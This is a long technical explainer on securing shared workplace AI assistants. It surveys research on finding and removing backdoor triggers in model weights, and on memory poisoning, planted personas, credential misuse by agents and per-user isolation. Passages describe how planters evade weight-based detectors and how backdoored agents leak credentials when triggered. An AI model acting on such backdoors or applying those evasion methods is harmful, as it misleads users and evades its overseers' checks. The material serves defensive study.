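This account of group chats relies on OpenAI's description, since Pluto Security tested only Claude Tag. A real group chat might not follow the described rules perfectly. Claude made an error of its own in Pluto Security's test, when it misdescribed how widely its own note applied.

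### What each design gains and gives up

Claude Tag's memory saves a team from repeating explanations. Someone who joins a project in its third month can get answers that reflect decisions from the first month. If a convention is wrong, one person can correct it for everybody. ChatGPT's group chats couldn't do this across conversations, because each new group started without any memory of earlier ones.

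In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Feature Request*, a user complained that people had to repeat the same context in group chats and that ChatGPT treated the group's creator like a stranger. The user proposed an option to load the creator's memory and custom instructions, and argued that using only one person's memory would prevent privacy problems. It probably wouldn't, because ChatGPT could reveal details about the creator to the whole group. If a malicious document had planted a false note in the creator's memory, that note could also affect the other members.

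ChatGPT Business, an OpenAI product for companies, ties each person's memories to their own account and doesn't share them with other users in the same workspace. This would keep the employee's note about the client from colleagues, along with any useful note about how the client likes its reports.

Anthropic's change to channel notes is meant to keep most of the benefit while limiting how far instructions spread. An instruction for one public channel no longer goes everywhere, but the analytics team may have to ask about a decision that Claude would previously have known about. The workspace notes remain the weak point because Claude can write them in any public channel and reads them even in private ones. A company could reduce that risk by reviewing these notes regularly, and there should be fewer to review now that most conventions can stay in their own channels.

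Claude Tag also offers direct messages, which Wu recommended to Nolan for very sensitive material such as personnel data. Colleagues can't see these conversations, but they remain in the company's records because Anthropic stores the transcript and notes with the workspace. On the Enterprise plan, a company can read the transcripts through an interface for compliance checks.

Anthropic advises teams to put long instructions in a document or code repository that Claude can read, and to keep memory for short, stable facts. This also helps security, because a repository normally keeps a version history that the team could use to trace an odd rule about a client.

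## Finding and removing a trigger in a model's weights

A backdoor in a model's weights isn't stored as text, so a team can't search for it the way it can search its documents for an odd rule about a client. Ordinary safety tests usually miss it too, because testers who don't know the trigger leave it out. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. SmolLM2, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which gives about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of four tokens. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 185 million years.

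More sophisticated searches have also done poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public contest in which a search guided by the model's gradients reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 is perfect, and sampling random sentences did about as well. Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a backdoor leaves even when nobody uses the trigger.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

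Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model. The defender needs the model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about six harmless fine-tunes of the same base, which can be for a different task. The defender doesn't need the training data or any reason to suspect a backdoor.

The method uses one harmless fine-tune as a reference and subtracts its weights from the suspect's. It then measures how strongly this difference, $\Delta W$, acts on each token in the vocabulary:

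$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \left\|\Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k]\right\|$$

Here $x_l[k]$ is the list of numbers that normally represents token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$. The defender measures this list on the trusted base model. $\mathcal{M}_l$ is the set of weight matrices that first receive it. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular token, it should have changed these matrices in a way that affects that token unusually strongly.

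The raw score is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Between two unrelated harmless fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score among harmless models:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_{null}(k)}{s_{null}(k)}$$

where $\mu_{null}(k)$ and $s_{null}(k)$ are the average and standard deviation for that token across pairs of harmless fine-tunes. The method takes each token's highest $z$ in the early layers, ignores punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the top token.

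Khilar tested this on models that answered questions about capital cities. When a trigger phrase was present, the models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. In all 14 main tests, the top token was part of the trigger phrase. Eight of the models were versions of SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. Khilar fixed the formula before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. However, Khilar later used the GPT-2 triggers to help decide which layers to read.

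Khilar didn't test the full method on any model above half a billion parameters, and workplace models are far larger. On a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, another detector that uses only weights scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. According to Khilar, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models.

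A planter who knows about the method can defeat it. The method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the planter kept the backdoor out of just the first six layers, but it failed on all 16 models in which the planter kept the backdoor out of more layers and disguised the fact. It also failed on eight models that a planter who knew the formula had trained to keep the trigger's score low. In these eight, the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary answers were as accurate as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each network, so a shortlist of candidates might find it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms a shortlist would cause.

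### Scanning a downloaded model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that runs the model. It needs the model files but no extra training, and it doesn't assume a particular trigger or planted behaviour.

The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It prompts the model with the markers that normally structure a chat and collects the output. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that this prompting can often recover whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and tests each one in a prompt. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. If the planted output is fixed, the trigger also makes the model's next words much more predictable.

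*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

The 36 of 41 result is weak evidence that the scanner would work on a planted persona, which would give a different answer to every question. Microsoft says that varied outputs make a trigger harder to reconstruct. In a test, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code. BAIT, the tool that won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, has a similar limit, because it works only if the planter chose a fixed output text. It searches for that text instead of the trigger, by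 trying each token as a possible first word and checking whether the model strongly predicts a particular continuation.

A model may also memorise little of the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them.

### Probing a model from outside

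A company that reaches a model only through a provider's interface can't use either method. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that needs only the model's answers. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses and uses it as a probe. Before answering an incoming message, the software sends the model the probe with the message attached and checks whether the refusal changes.

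The model should still refuse the probe unless the message contains a trigger. A trigger applies to the whole input, so it makes the model much more likely to answer the probe. The defender doesn't need to know what the planter wants, because the check only tests whether the model refuses. A harmless probe wouldn't work, since the model would answer it with or without a trigger.

With $p$ as the probe and $x$ as the message, the software flags the message when

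$$D\left(M(\cdot \mid p),\, M(\cdot \mid p + x)\right) > \epsilon$$

$M(\cdot \mid p)$ is the range of answers the model gives to $p$, $D$ measures how far apart two such ranges are, and $\epsilon$ is the threshold for raising an alarm. The software estimates $D$ by sampling the first ten words of ten answers to each input and comparing their meanings. Ten words are enough because a model normally refuses at the start of its answer. The software can sample the answers to the probe alone in advance.

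Yi and colleagues tested this on 14 backdoored models, including versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and five models poisoned through human feedback, as Rando and Tramèr described. The check caught every triggered request with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. The average AUROC was 99.6%, but it fell to 93.7% when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words. Using three probes raised that to 96.5%.

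At a 5% false-alarm rate, a company with 10,000 harmless messages a day would wrongly flag about 500 of them. The high AUROC suggests that a stricter threshold could work, but the main results don't include a detection rate for one.

All the triggered messages in these tests were harmful requests, but the check should also catch a harmless message with a trigger, such as the colleague's question about the client, because the probe supplies the harmful request. The check works only if the trigger weakens the model's refusals, so it would miss a persona that gave bad advice and still refused the probe. It could also miss a trigger outside the message, such as a date in the system prompt, because the model would see the same date when given the probe alone.

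### Training a model to report its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models to output their own triggers. They call this "backdoor self-awareness", but the term means only that a model can output its trigger when the trigger isn't in the prompt.

They began by reversing the question-and-answer pairs in the poisoned training data, so that the model learned to predict the question from the answer. That alone taught it almost nothing about the trigger. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed a trigger $s'$ and the software tried it on ten requests. The reward was

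$$R(s') = \frac{R_{ASR}(s') + R_{ASR}(s') \cdot R_{length}(s')}{2}$$

where $R_{ASR}$ is the share of requests on which the proposed trigger worked and $R_{length}$ is higher for shorter triggers. A short trigger that doesn't work therefore earns nothing. Because working triggers were rare at first, the researchers saved promising guesses and reused them in later training.

They tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the models' best guess out of five overlapped with the real trigger by at most 0.008 on average, where 1 is an exact match. Afterwards, the averages ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. Four of the five models improved suddenly, but the coding model improved gradually because it kept finding other phrases that led to insecure code even though nobody had planted them.

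Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to build a filter that checks incoming messages for the trigger or something close to it. They also used them for unlearning, which means further training on safe answers to requests that contain the trigger. In addition, they retested Yi and colleagues' probe. The detection rates below are measured at a 5% false alarm rate.

| What the trigger does | Caught by probe | Caught by filter | Attack success before unlearning | After unlearning |
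|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocks harmful answers | 100% | 99.8% | 79.4% | 4.7% |
| Unlocks harmful answers, planted with harmless-looking examples | 0.8% | 99.3% | 67.3% | 5.1% |
| Makes the model ignore limits in its system prompt | 0.5% | 98.4% | 85.4% | 4.9% |
| Produces gibberish | 90.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Produces insecure code | 1.5% | 100% | 53.6% | 0% |

The probe's failure on insecure code is understandable, because that trigger doesn't need to affect refusals. Its failure in the second row is more worrying, because that trigger does unlock harmful answers, and Shen and colleagues don't explain why the probe missed it. The near-perfect results Yi and colleagues reported may therefore not apply to every backdoor that removes refusals.

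The filter's results also depend on generous assumptions about the defender, who has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, be able to train the model, and have the poisoned data. The data is needed for the reversal step, without which reinforcement learning failed. A provider that fine-tunes models on customers' data might meet these conditions, but a company that downloads a finished model usually wouldn't. The trigger also appeared in 10% or 20% of the training examples, so a defender with the data might have found it by looking for repeated phrases.

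### Broad and contextual triggers

Most of these tests used a fixed word or phrase, but the trigger in the office example is a client, whom people might mention by name, by project or by the name of a contact. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger such as the current year looks ordinary. Krčo and colleagues cite research on triggers split across a conversation, which a filter that reads one message at a time could miss. They also cite a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. A company that fine-tunes a model after scanning it should therefore scan it again.

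Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method for broad triggers. They take a clean public model, which can come from another family, and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the planted behaviour. They then run both models on a separate set of prompts and rank these by how much the activations differ. Prompts related to the trigger should also rank highly, which gives the defender a clue even if none of them contains the trigger itself.

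One of their backdoors, which resembles a planted role switch, made the model take on an inappropriately romantic tone when a user revealed that they were emotionally vulnerable. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first and a random order scores about 0.02. This backdoor scored 0.62. A backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask about policy scored only 0.32.

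They also tested a behaviour that no researcher had planted, the censorship of sensitive political topics in Alibaba's released Qwen2.5 model, and the score was 0.49. This is some evidence that the method can work outside staged experiments. But the researchers knew which topics to look for and had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers they were testing. A real defender might not have such prompts and would still have to work out what the high-ranking prompts had in common.

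In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning instead of exact words. Their tools worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew the planted behaviour. A scan that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no trigger of this kind.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. The mathematical proofs Khilar cites for this cover certain kinds of neural network and assume that the attacker builds the weights directly. Someone who can only poison training data has less control, and Khilar cites a 2026 argument that backdoors planted this way can be reconstructed.

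### Retraining, filtering or replacing the model

Ordinary retraining does not reliably remove a trigger. Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored models on clean data for one pass, and the attacks still succeeded 99% of the time. In Zhan and colleagues' coding models, retraining reduced the attack success rate much more but did not eliminate the attacks. Unlearning worked better in Shen and colleagues' tests because they had already recovered the trigger. However, it worsened one model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions, from 86.8 to 70.4.

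Editing the weights directly is difficult because the part of a model that reveals a trigger may not be the part that makes it work. When Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models with a harmless trigger that switches the language. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Other features controlled it, and suppressing them could stop the switch.

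A different edit, which makes the early layers ignore the recovered token, worked better, but deleting that token from the prompt worked at least as well. Over six triggers, the edit cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 10%, and deletion cut it to 5% without making ordinary answers less accurate. Khilar prefers deletion for this reason, though the edit stays with the model when someone copies it.

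Filters have to cover more than the exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words can activate it too. Some attackers prevent this by also training the model on phrases that nearly match the trigger. In Shen and colleagues' tests, one trigger was meant to work only when four words appeared in the right order. If the trigger is a client's name, the company can't delete it from every message and still use the assistant for that client's work.

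Replacing the model is the most dependable remedy. Microsoft's scanner doesn't repair the models it flags, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes discarding a flagged model as the main option. The replacement has to come from a trusted source or from before the tampering. If the backdoor came from the company's own fine-tuning data, training a new model on the same data could plant it again. It would be sensible to filter out the trigger at once, where possible, and replace the model as soon as a clean one is ready.

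A company that rents a model and can't inspect its weights can't use Khilar's method, Microsoft's scanner or Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison, and it can't carry out Shen and colleagues' training itself. It can filter messages for a trigger it already knows about, and it can use Yi and colleagues' probe. The probe requires sending the provider a harmful request with every message, so the company should get the provider's agreement first.

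It can also check what the assistant does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out credentials only when the system date is in 2026, and proposes checking the agent's tool calls, which requires no access to its weights. Such checks could stop the agent from sending the credentials, but catching a bad answer would take a separate filter on what the assistant writes.

If the company suspects a trigger in a custom version that a contractor fine-tuned through the provider's service, it can go back to the provider's standard model. If it suspects a trigger in the standard model, it can switch to another model or ask the provider to investigate.

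## How many people a planted switch reaches, and what resets and isolation stop

Replacing a tampered model removes the backdoor for everyone, because they all use the same weights. A role switch stored outside the weights would remain. It might affect only the person who planted it or everyone in the company, depending on whose sessions read it.

| Where the condition is | Who can plant it | Who reads it | Does a new chat clear it? | Does per-user isolation contain it? | What removes it |
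|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A data supplier, a fine-tuning contractor or the publisher of a model file | Everyone who uses the model | No | No | Replacing the model |
| System prompt or custom instructions | An administrator, a supplier or, in some products, any channel member | Everyone in the deployment or channel | No | No | Restoring an earlier version |
| Private chat | The user, or the author of something the assistant reads | That user | Yes | Yes | Starting a new chat |
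| Shared thread | Any participant | Every participant | Usually | Yes, if each person has a separate history | Leaving the thread, or clearing its history |
| Shared document | Anyone who can edit it | Anyone whose question brings it up | No | No | Correcting the file and deleting notes saved from it |
| One user's memory | That user, or the author of something the assistant reads | That user | No | Yes | Deleting the note and its copies |
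| Team memory | Any member, or the author of something the assistant reads | Everyone the memory covers | No | Only by ending the sharing | Deleting the note and its copies |

Starting a new thread usually stops a switch planted in a shared thread, but not always, because a new thread in Claude Tag can still read the channel's history. Isolating users from each other doesn't stop a switch planted in the weights, system prompt or shared documents, because the company deliberately gives everyone the same copy.

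### Why sharing makes the harm worse

Someone who plants a persona in their own chat knows about it and can recognise a strange answer. In the office example, the colleague never saw the employee's message, so they have no reason to connect a bad answer with it. They may also trust the answer more because it comes from a tool the company chose, and could treat a claim as company policy even if they would doubt it in an email from a stranger.

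A shared assistant may also hold logins that belong to several people. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested how the wording of a memory affects whether an agent misuses another user's account. Without memory, a DeepSeek model never did so in 35 runs. When the memory contained the credential as a plain record, the model misused the account in 31 runs and completed 11 tasks instead of 30. Adding a tag to the record reduced the misuse to 23 runs, and adding a caution as well reduced it to one. The same caution helped much less with Claude Sonnet, which still misused the account in 16 runs. The DeepSeek model never misused the account when the memory described a past episode and tied the credential to its owner.

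In a simulated shop, the model accessed other customers' data no more often with memory than without it, even though another customer's record was among the top five notes in 86 of 115 tasks. The paper treats this as a limit of the effect and warns against reading it as proof that memory is safe there.

Finally, the wrong person may get the blame, because the log of the bad answer contains the colleague's name and question. An investigator who reads only that session might conclude that the colleague had jailbroken the assistant. The software can prevent this by recording who wrote each note and keeping that record when it summarises or copies the note. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested such records on 50 four-step chains, and the records identified the writer correctly every time. A name doesn't prove bad intent, though. Yang and colleagues showed that a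 convention written in good faith can also spoil someone else's work.

### Estimating the number of affected sessions

A simple formula gives the expected number of affected sessions:

$$N = U \times s \times p_{trigger} \times p_{comply} \times d$$

Here $U$ is the number of users whose sessions can read the planted instruction, $s$ is the number of sessions each user has per day, and $d$ is the number of days before someone removes the instruction. The chance that a session contains the trigger is $p_{trigger}$, and the chance that the model then follows the instruction is $p_{comply}$.

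In an example with invented numbers, a company has 400 users who each have five sessions a day. The trigger comes up in 1% of sessions, the model complies half the time, and the planted switch lasts 20 days. That gives 400 × 5 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 20 = 200 affected sessions.

If only one person's sessions read the planted switch, the expected number of sessions with trouble is 0.5. That person has 100 sessions in the 20 days, each with a 0.5% chance of trouble, so the chance of any trouble is about 39%. If everyone's sessions can read the switch but the software deletes stored notes after seven days, the expected number is 70.

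The formula assumes that the chances are the same for everyone, every day. In practice, a client's name comes up mostly among the people who work for that client. If 40 people met the trigger in 10% of their sessions and nobody else did, there would still be 200 bad sessions, but each of the 40 would have about five. They would be more likely to notice a pattern than 400 people who each had one bad session every 40 days.

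No study has measured $p_{comply}$ for a planted persona in a workplace. The nearest figures come from MemoryDojo, where planted text affected between 7.8% and 21.0% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Replacing the example's two chances, whose product is 0.5%, with 7.8% would raise the total from 200 to 3,120. That is probably far too high for a whole company, because the later tasks in MemoryDojo were all the same kind as the task in which the researchers planted the text.

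The formula also assumes that planted text stays gone once someone wipes it. But MemoryDojo's agents copied planted text into newer notes, and Lin and colleagues cite *Zombie Agents*, a study in which later memory updates renewed a planted instruction, so it kept working across sessions.

Such renewal could make a seven-day limit useless in a shared store. Suppose one in ten affected sessions saves a new copy of the planted note, and each copy has its own seven days. With ten affected sessions a day, the store would gain about one copy a day and would almost always contain an unexpired one. With a single reader, a new copy would appear about once every 400 days, so the planted note would probably expire on time. A company that relies on time limits should therefore make copies inherit the original note's expiry date.

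### What a context reset clears

Starting a new chat clears only the old conversation. A persona in the system prompt, or in memory that the software loads every time, returns before the user types anything. A persona trained into the model's weights also remains, because a reset doesn't change them. A persona in searchable notes or documents returns only when a related subject comes up, so an employee who starts a new chat and asks a test question may wrongly conclude that the reset worked.

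*Bad Memory* (2026) found that the persistence of planted text varied substantially between systems, models, attackers' goals and sequences of sessions. A reset that worked on one assistant is therefore only weak evidence that it will work on another.

When a conversation gets too long for the context window, some products replace the older messages with a summary and carry on. People can easily confuse this with starting a new chat, but the summary can repeat an instruction whose original message may be gone. It can also leave out that only one person asked for it, so that "Sam wants this tone for the client" becomes "the team uses this tone for the client".

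Research on memory notes suggests this worry is realistic. Lin and colleagues describe a test by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent was then asked related questions in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agent rely on the claim less.

Deleting a planted note from stored memory doesn't remove it from open conversations where the assistant has already loaded it, and a new chat started before the deletion can load the note again. It is therefore safer to delete the note first and then start a new chat.

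Deleting all of an agent's memory may not remove everything it stored. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial agents, with 732 conversations for each. Deletion substantially reduced how much personal information the agents later revealed, but every agent still revealed some. A likely reason, described in *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), is that an agent may copy information into summaries, search data and caches that remain after it deletes the original. The audit looked at facts about users, so it doesn't show that a planted persona would also survive.

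A stricter system would delete everything derived from a bad note, but this can destroy a lot of useful memory. Lin and colleagues report an experiment with LinEra, a system that records which text the model could see when it wrote each summary. When someone deletes a piece of that text, LinEra also makes every summary based on it unreadable. The table shows the effect of deleting 1% of the turns in ten long conversations. The last two columns give F1 scores for answers to questions about the conversations.

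| How the agent had summarised | Derived memories lost | Score before deletion | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

A company can lose much less useful information when it deletes notes if its assistant writes many small notes instead of a few long ones. In this test, the assistant also gave better answers with small notes even before any deletions.

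Restoring an older copy of the memory creates another risk, because the copy may contain a note that somebody has since deleted. Lin and colleagues state the requirement for a safe restoration as

$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

$L(M_{t_0})$ is the memory the assistant was using at the earlier time $t_0$, and $P_t$ applies the deletions and access rules in force now, at time $t$. The restored memory should therefore match the old one except where a later decision has removed something or changed who may read it.

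Switching memory off isn't a complete reset either. Das and colleagues, whose study the same survey covers, gave agents misaligned goals through their system prompts. After the researchers disabled the memory feature, some agents still passed the goals to later agents through shared files.

### How per-user isolation works

The software must first identify who is asking. It can then keep other people's notes out of the session at three points: when it chooses which store to search, when it selects notes from that store, and just before it gives the selected text to the model.

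The simplest arrangement gives each person or group a separate store, so a search can't return data from anyone else's. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) went further and gave each department its own model instance as well as its own documents. None of the test prompts got one department's instance to reveal another's data. Colleagues in the same department would still share an instance.

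Separate memory stores don't guarantee privacy. To save computing time, the software that runs a model may cache its work on one request and reuse it when another user's request begins with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used this shared cache to recover large parts of other users' queries. This weakness exposes what people ask but doesn't let an attacker plant instructions.

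Many products instead keep everyone's notes in one store, label each note with its owner and filter by that label. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how Mem0, an open-source memory system, does this. ChatGPT and the standard Claude product tie memories to a person's account, unlike Claude Tag.

*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) gives a simple version of such a filter, written for several agents that use one memory:

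$$visible(m, a) = \begin{cases} \text{True} & \text{if agent } a \text{ owns note } m \\ \text{True} & \text{if } m \text{ has the label "shared"} \\ \text{False} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a note's sharing label is missing or garbled, the software treats the note as private. Such an error may keep the team from seeing a useful note, but it won't expose a private one. The same rule would work for people instead of agents if the system identifies them correctly.

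Neo4j's product documentation page *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that putting a user's identifier in a note's metadata doesn't automatically limit every search. One of Neo4j's message searches accepts a session identifier but doesn't filter by it. Neo4j also advises against correcting this by filtering a short list of results afterwards, because the relevant notes may be missing from that list. *AIM* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the access rules inside the search index, so the search never considers other people's private notes.

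*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports tests, dated 30 May 2026, of how well a real memory service filtered its search results. The service returned 72 of the 164 notes it should have withheld and failed to return four of the 28 it should have provided. A company should test for both kinds of error before it relies on a filter.

The software can run a last check on the finished context, after assembling it and before the model answers. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes such a check, which can catch text that an earlier filter missed. The software still has to track where each piece of text came from. A summary of three people's notes has no single owner, so the software has to check all three owners.

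*MemLeak*, a 2026 paper by Mudgal and colleagues, compared three controls: separate stores, ownership filters and a check on the returned context. Lin and colleagues report that private information passed between simulated users because a common search returned other people's entries. Each control could block this route. A planted note would need the same route to get from one person's memory into another's session, so the controls should stop it too. But *MemLeak* studied disclosure rather than planted notes, and none of the three controls would stop a note that the employee had legitimately shared with the team.

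A company shouldn't replace these controls with an instruction to respect people's privacy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites privacy leaks of roughly 40% in summaries of meetings with several people, even when the prompt contained explicit privacy instructions. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) write that an agent can expose information outside its final answer, so filtering only that answer would miss some leaks.

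### SMSR and its guarantee

Isolation can't protect a team from a note it has chosen to share. Another approach is to accept that a few bad notes will get into the common store and limit their effect. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines two such defences and derives an upper bound on the attack's success rate.

The first defence is a signature. When the assistant saves a note in the normal way, the server uses a secret key to calculate a code from the note's text, session and time. The software later ignores any note without a valid code. In Sharma's tests, this cut the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. With signatures alone, attacks by legitimate users still succeeded 93–100% of the time, because the server signs their notes too.

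The second defence is for legitimate users who plant notes. The software retrieves $m$ signed notes, picks $k$ of them at random and has the model answer using only those. It does this several times. Another model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the software returns an answer with the most common verdict. If $t$ of the retrieved notes are bad, the chance that one random sample contains none of them is

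$$p_{clean} = \frac{\binom{m-t}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

With $n$ samples, the chance that a majority contain at least one bad note is

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-p_{clean})^i\, p_{clean}^{\,n-i}$$

Sharma treats $\delta$ as the highest possible success rate for the attack because it is calculated for the worst case, in which the model gives the malicious answer whenever a bad note is present. If one of 20 retrieved notes is bad, a sample of five notes has a 75% chance of excluding it. With five such samples, $\delta$ is 10.4%, and the measured success rate was 8.0%.

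| Bad notes | Limit, 20 retrieved notes | Measured | Limit, small store | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | Not tested | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | Not tested | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The small store contained ten honest notes plus the bad ones. The defence therefore works best when there are many honest notes on a subject, and anyone who can add three bad notes overcomes most of it. Sharma suggests retrieving about 19 notes for every bad note the company expects, and limiting how many notes each person can write.

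The guarantee covers only a single question, so people who ask many questions can still get several bad answers. It also doesn't cover a backdoor in the model's weights. If it applied to the persona in the exposure estimate, the chance of compliance would fall from 0.5 to at most 0.104, and affected sessions would fall from 200 to about 42. But Sharma tested false statements about company policy, such as the wrong spending limit, and didn't test personas. The judge would have to recognise a persona's answers as malicious, which could be hard if they were only subtly bad.

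The proof also has a small gap because it assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five verdicts to win, but the software chooses whichever of the three possible verdicts is most common. Two malicious verdicts, two correct ones and one "neither" would be a tie, and the proof doesn't cover how the software would break the tie.

In a more realistic test, the attacker only sent messages to the agent, and the agent wrote the bad note itself. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 trials. It needs ten model calls for each question instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%.

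For a team assistant, accuracy might fall further, because random sampling is as likely to leave out an honest note as a bad one. If only one of 20 retrieved notes gives the agreed format for a client's reports, there is only a 10.4% chance that most of the samples will contain it, so the assistant will usually answer without it.

Sharma also tested a version of A-MemGuard, an earlier defence that compares the model's answers with and without memory, and uses the one without memory if they differ. Attacks succeeded against it 3.8% of the time, less often than against SMSR, but it puts no mathematical limit on that rate. It would also tend to discard a company's own rules, because the model can't know them without reading its memory.

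### Sharing some notes and keeping others private

People use a team assistant because it remembers what their colleagues have told it, so complete isolation would remove much of its value. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that multi-agent systems either share all their memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which stops knowledge from passing between them. The paper suggests role-based access, so that a project manager's agent could see summaries of a developer's work but not the code.

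Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, had already described a similar system. It keeps some notes private to the user they came from and lets users share others selectively. A graph records which people may use which agents, and which agents may use which documents and tools. Each note has a permanent record of when it was made and which agents, documents and tools contributed to it. When someone asks a question, the software checks that record against the person's current permissions and can show a filtered version of the note.

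Permissions can change, so a person who leaves a project can lose access to notes they could read the day before. The assistant also has to stop using an old decision when permissions change back. Lin and colleagues suggest testing both cases with a collaborator who loses access to a project and then regains it.

Permissions don't stop someone who is allowed to share notes from sharing a bad one, so shared notes need more controls, such as a named author, a limited scope, an expiry date and approval by a second person.

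The author's name helps an administrator find everything else that person planted. The scope reduces $U$ in the exposure formula, and the expiry date reduces $d$. If the employee's note applied only to the 40 people who work for the client, nobody else could trigger it by mentioning the client in passing. Approval, which works like second-person review of a system prompt, could keep the note out of the shared memory.

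*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes some of these controls. Owners have full control of a shared workspace, stewards can edit its contents, and viewers can use it with their own data but can't change the original. The workspace keeps task settings, generated code and earlier versions, but not conversations. A persona mentioned in a chat would therefore not carry over unless an owner or steward wrote it into the task settings.

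Software can do part of the approval. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) examines checks that run before a private note becomes shared. One, A-MemGuard's consistency checker, compares the note with the sources it cites and the five most similar notes already visible. It shares the note if every check passes and keeps it private if one fails. If there is nothing to check against, it requests evidence. The checker would work better against a false claim about a spending limit than against a request for a new persona, which is neither true nor false.

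Checking notes when they are written to memory can also miss harmful ones. Gao (2026), in *MemPoison*, found that such checks admit notes that look harmless but become harmful later, when a trigger appears or the assistant retrieves them together with other notes. A reviewer can test a new note on its own, but a busy team's memory holds too many notes to test every combination.

There is little evidence about how well these controls work together in an office. In *GateMem*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests of agent memory assume a single user and neglect the shared assistants of hospitals, workplaces and households. Tighter rules can also keep the team from getting information it is entitled to. Lin and colleagues mention a test in which a stricter policy on recalling memories reduced leaks but also made the agent share less permitted information.

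### One document in many private stores

Isolation stops a note from moving between people's stores, but the same document can plant a note in each store separately. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* states that its guarantee covers who can see a note, not whether the note is sound, so a note planted in the right person's store passes every ownership check.

Suppose all 400 users have private memories, and on the first day each asks the assistant about the same poisoned document. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 saved 97.0% of the planted notes about actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. At those rates, the document would plant its note in 388 stores with GPT-5.4 and 26 with Claude. Under the exposure formula, each poisoned store adds 0.5 affected sessions over 20 days, so the totals would be 194 sessions with GPT-5.4 and 13 with Claude.

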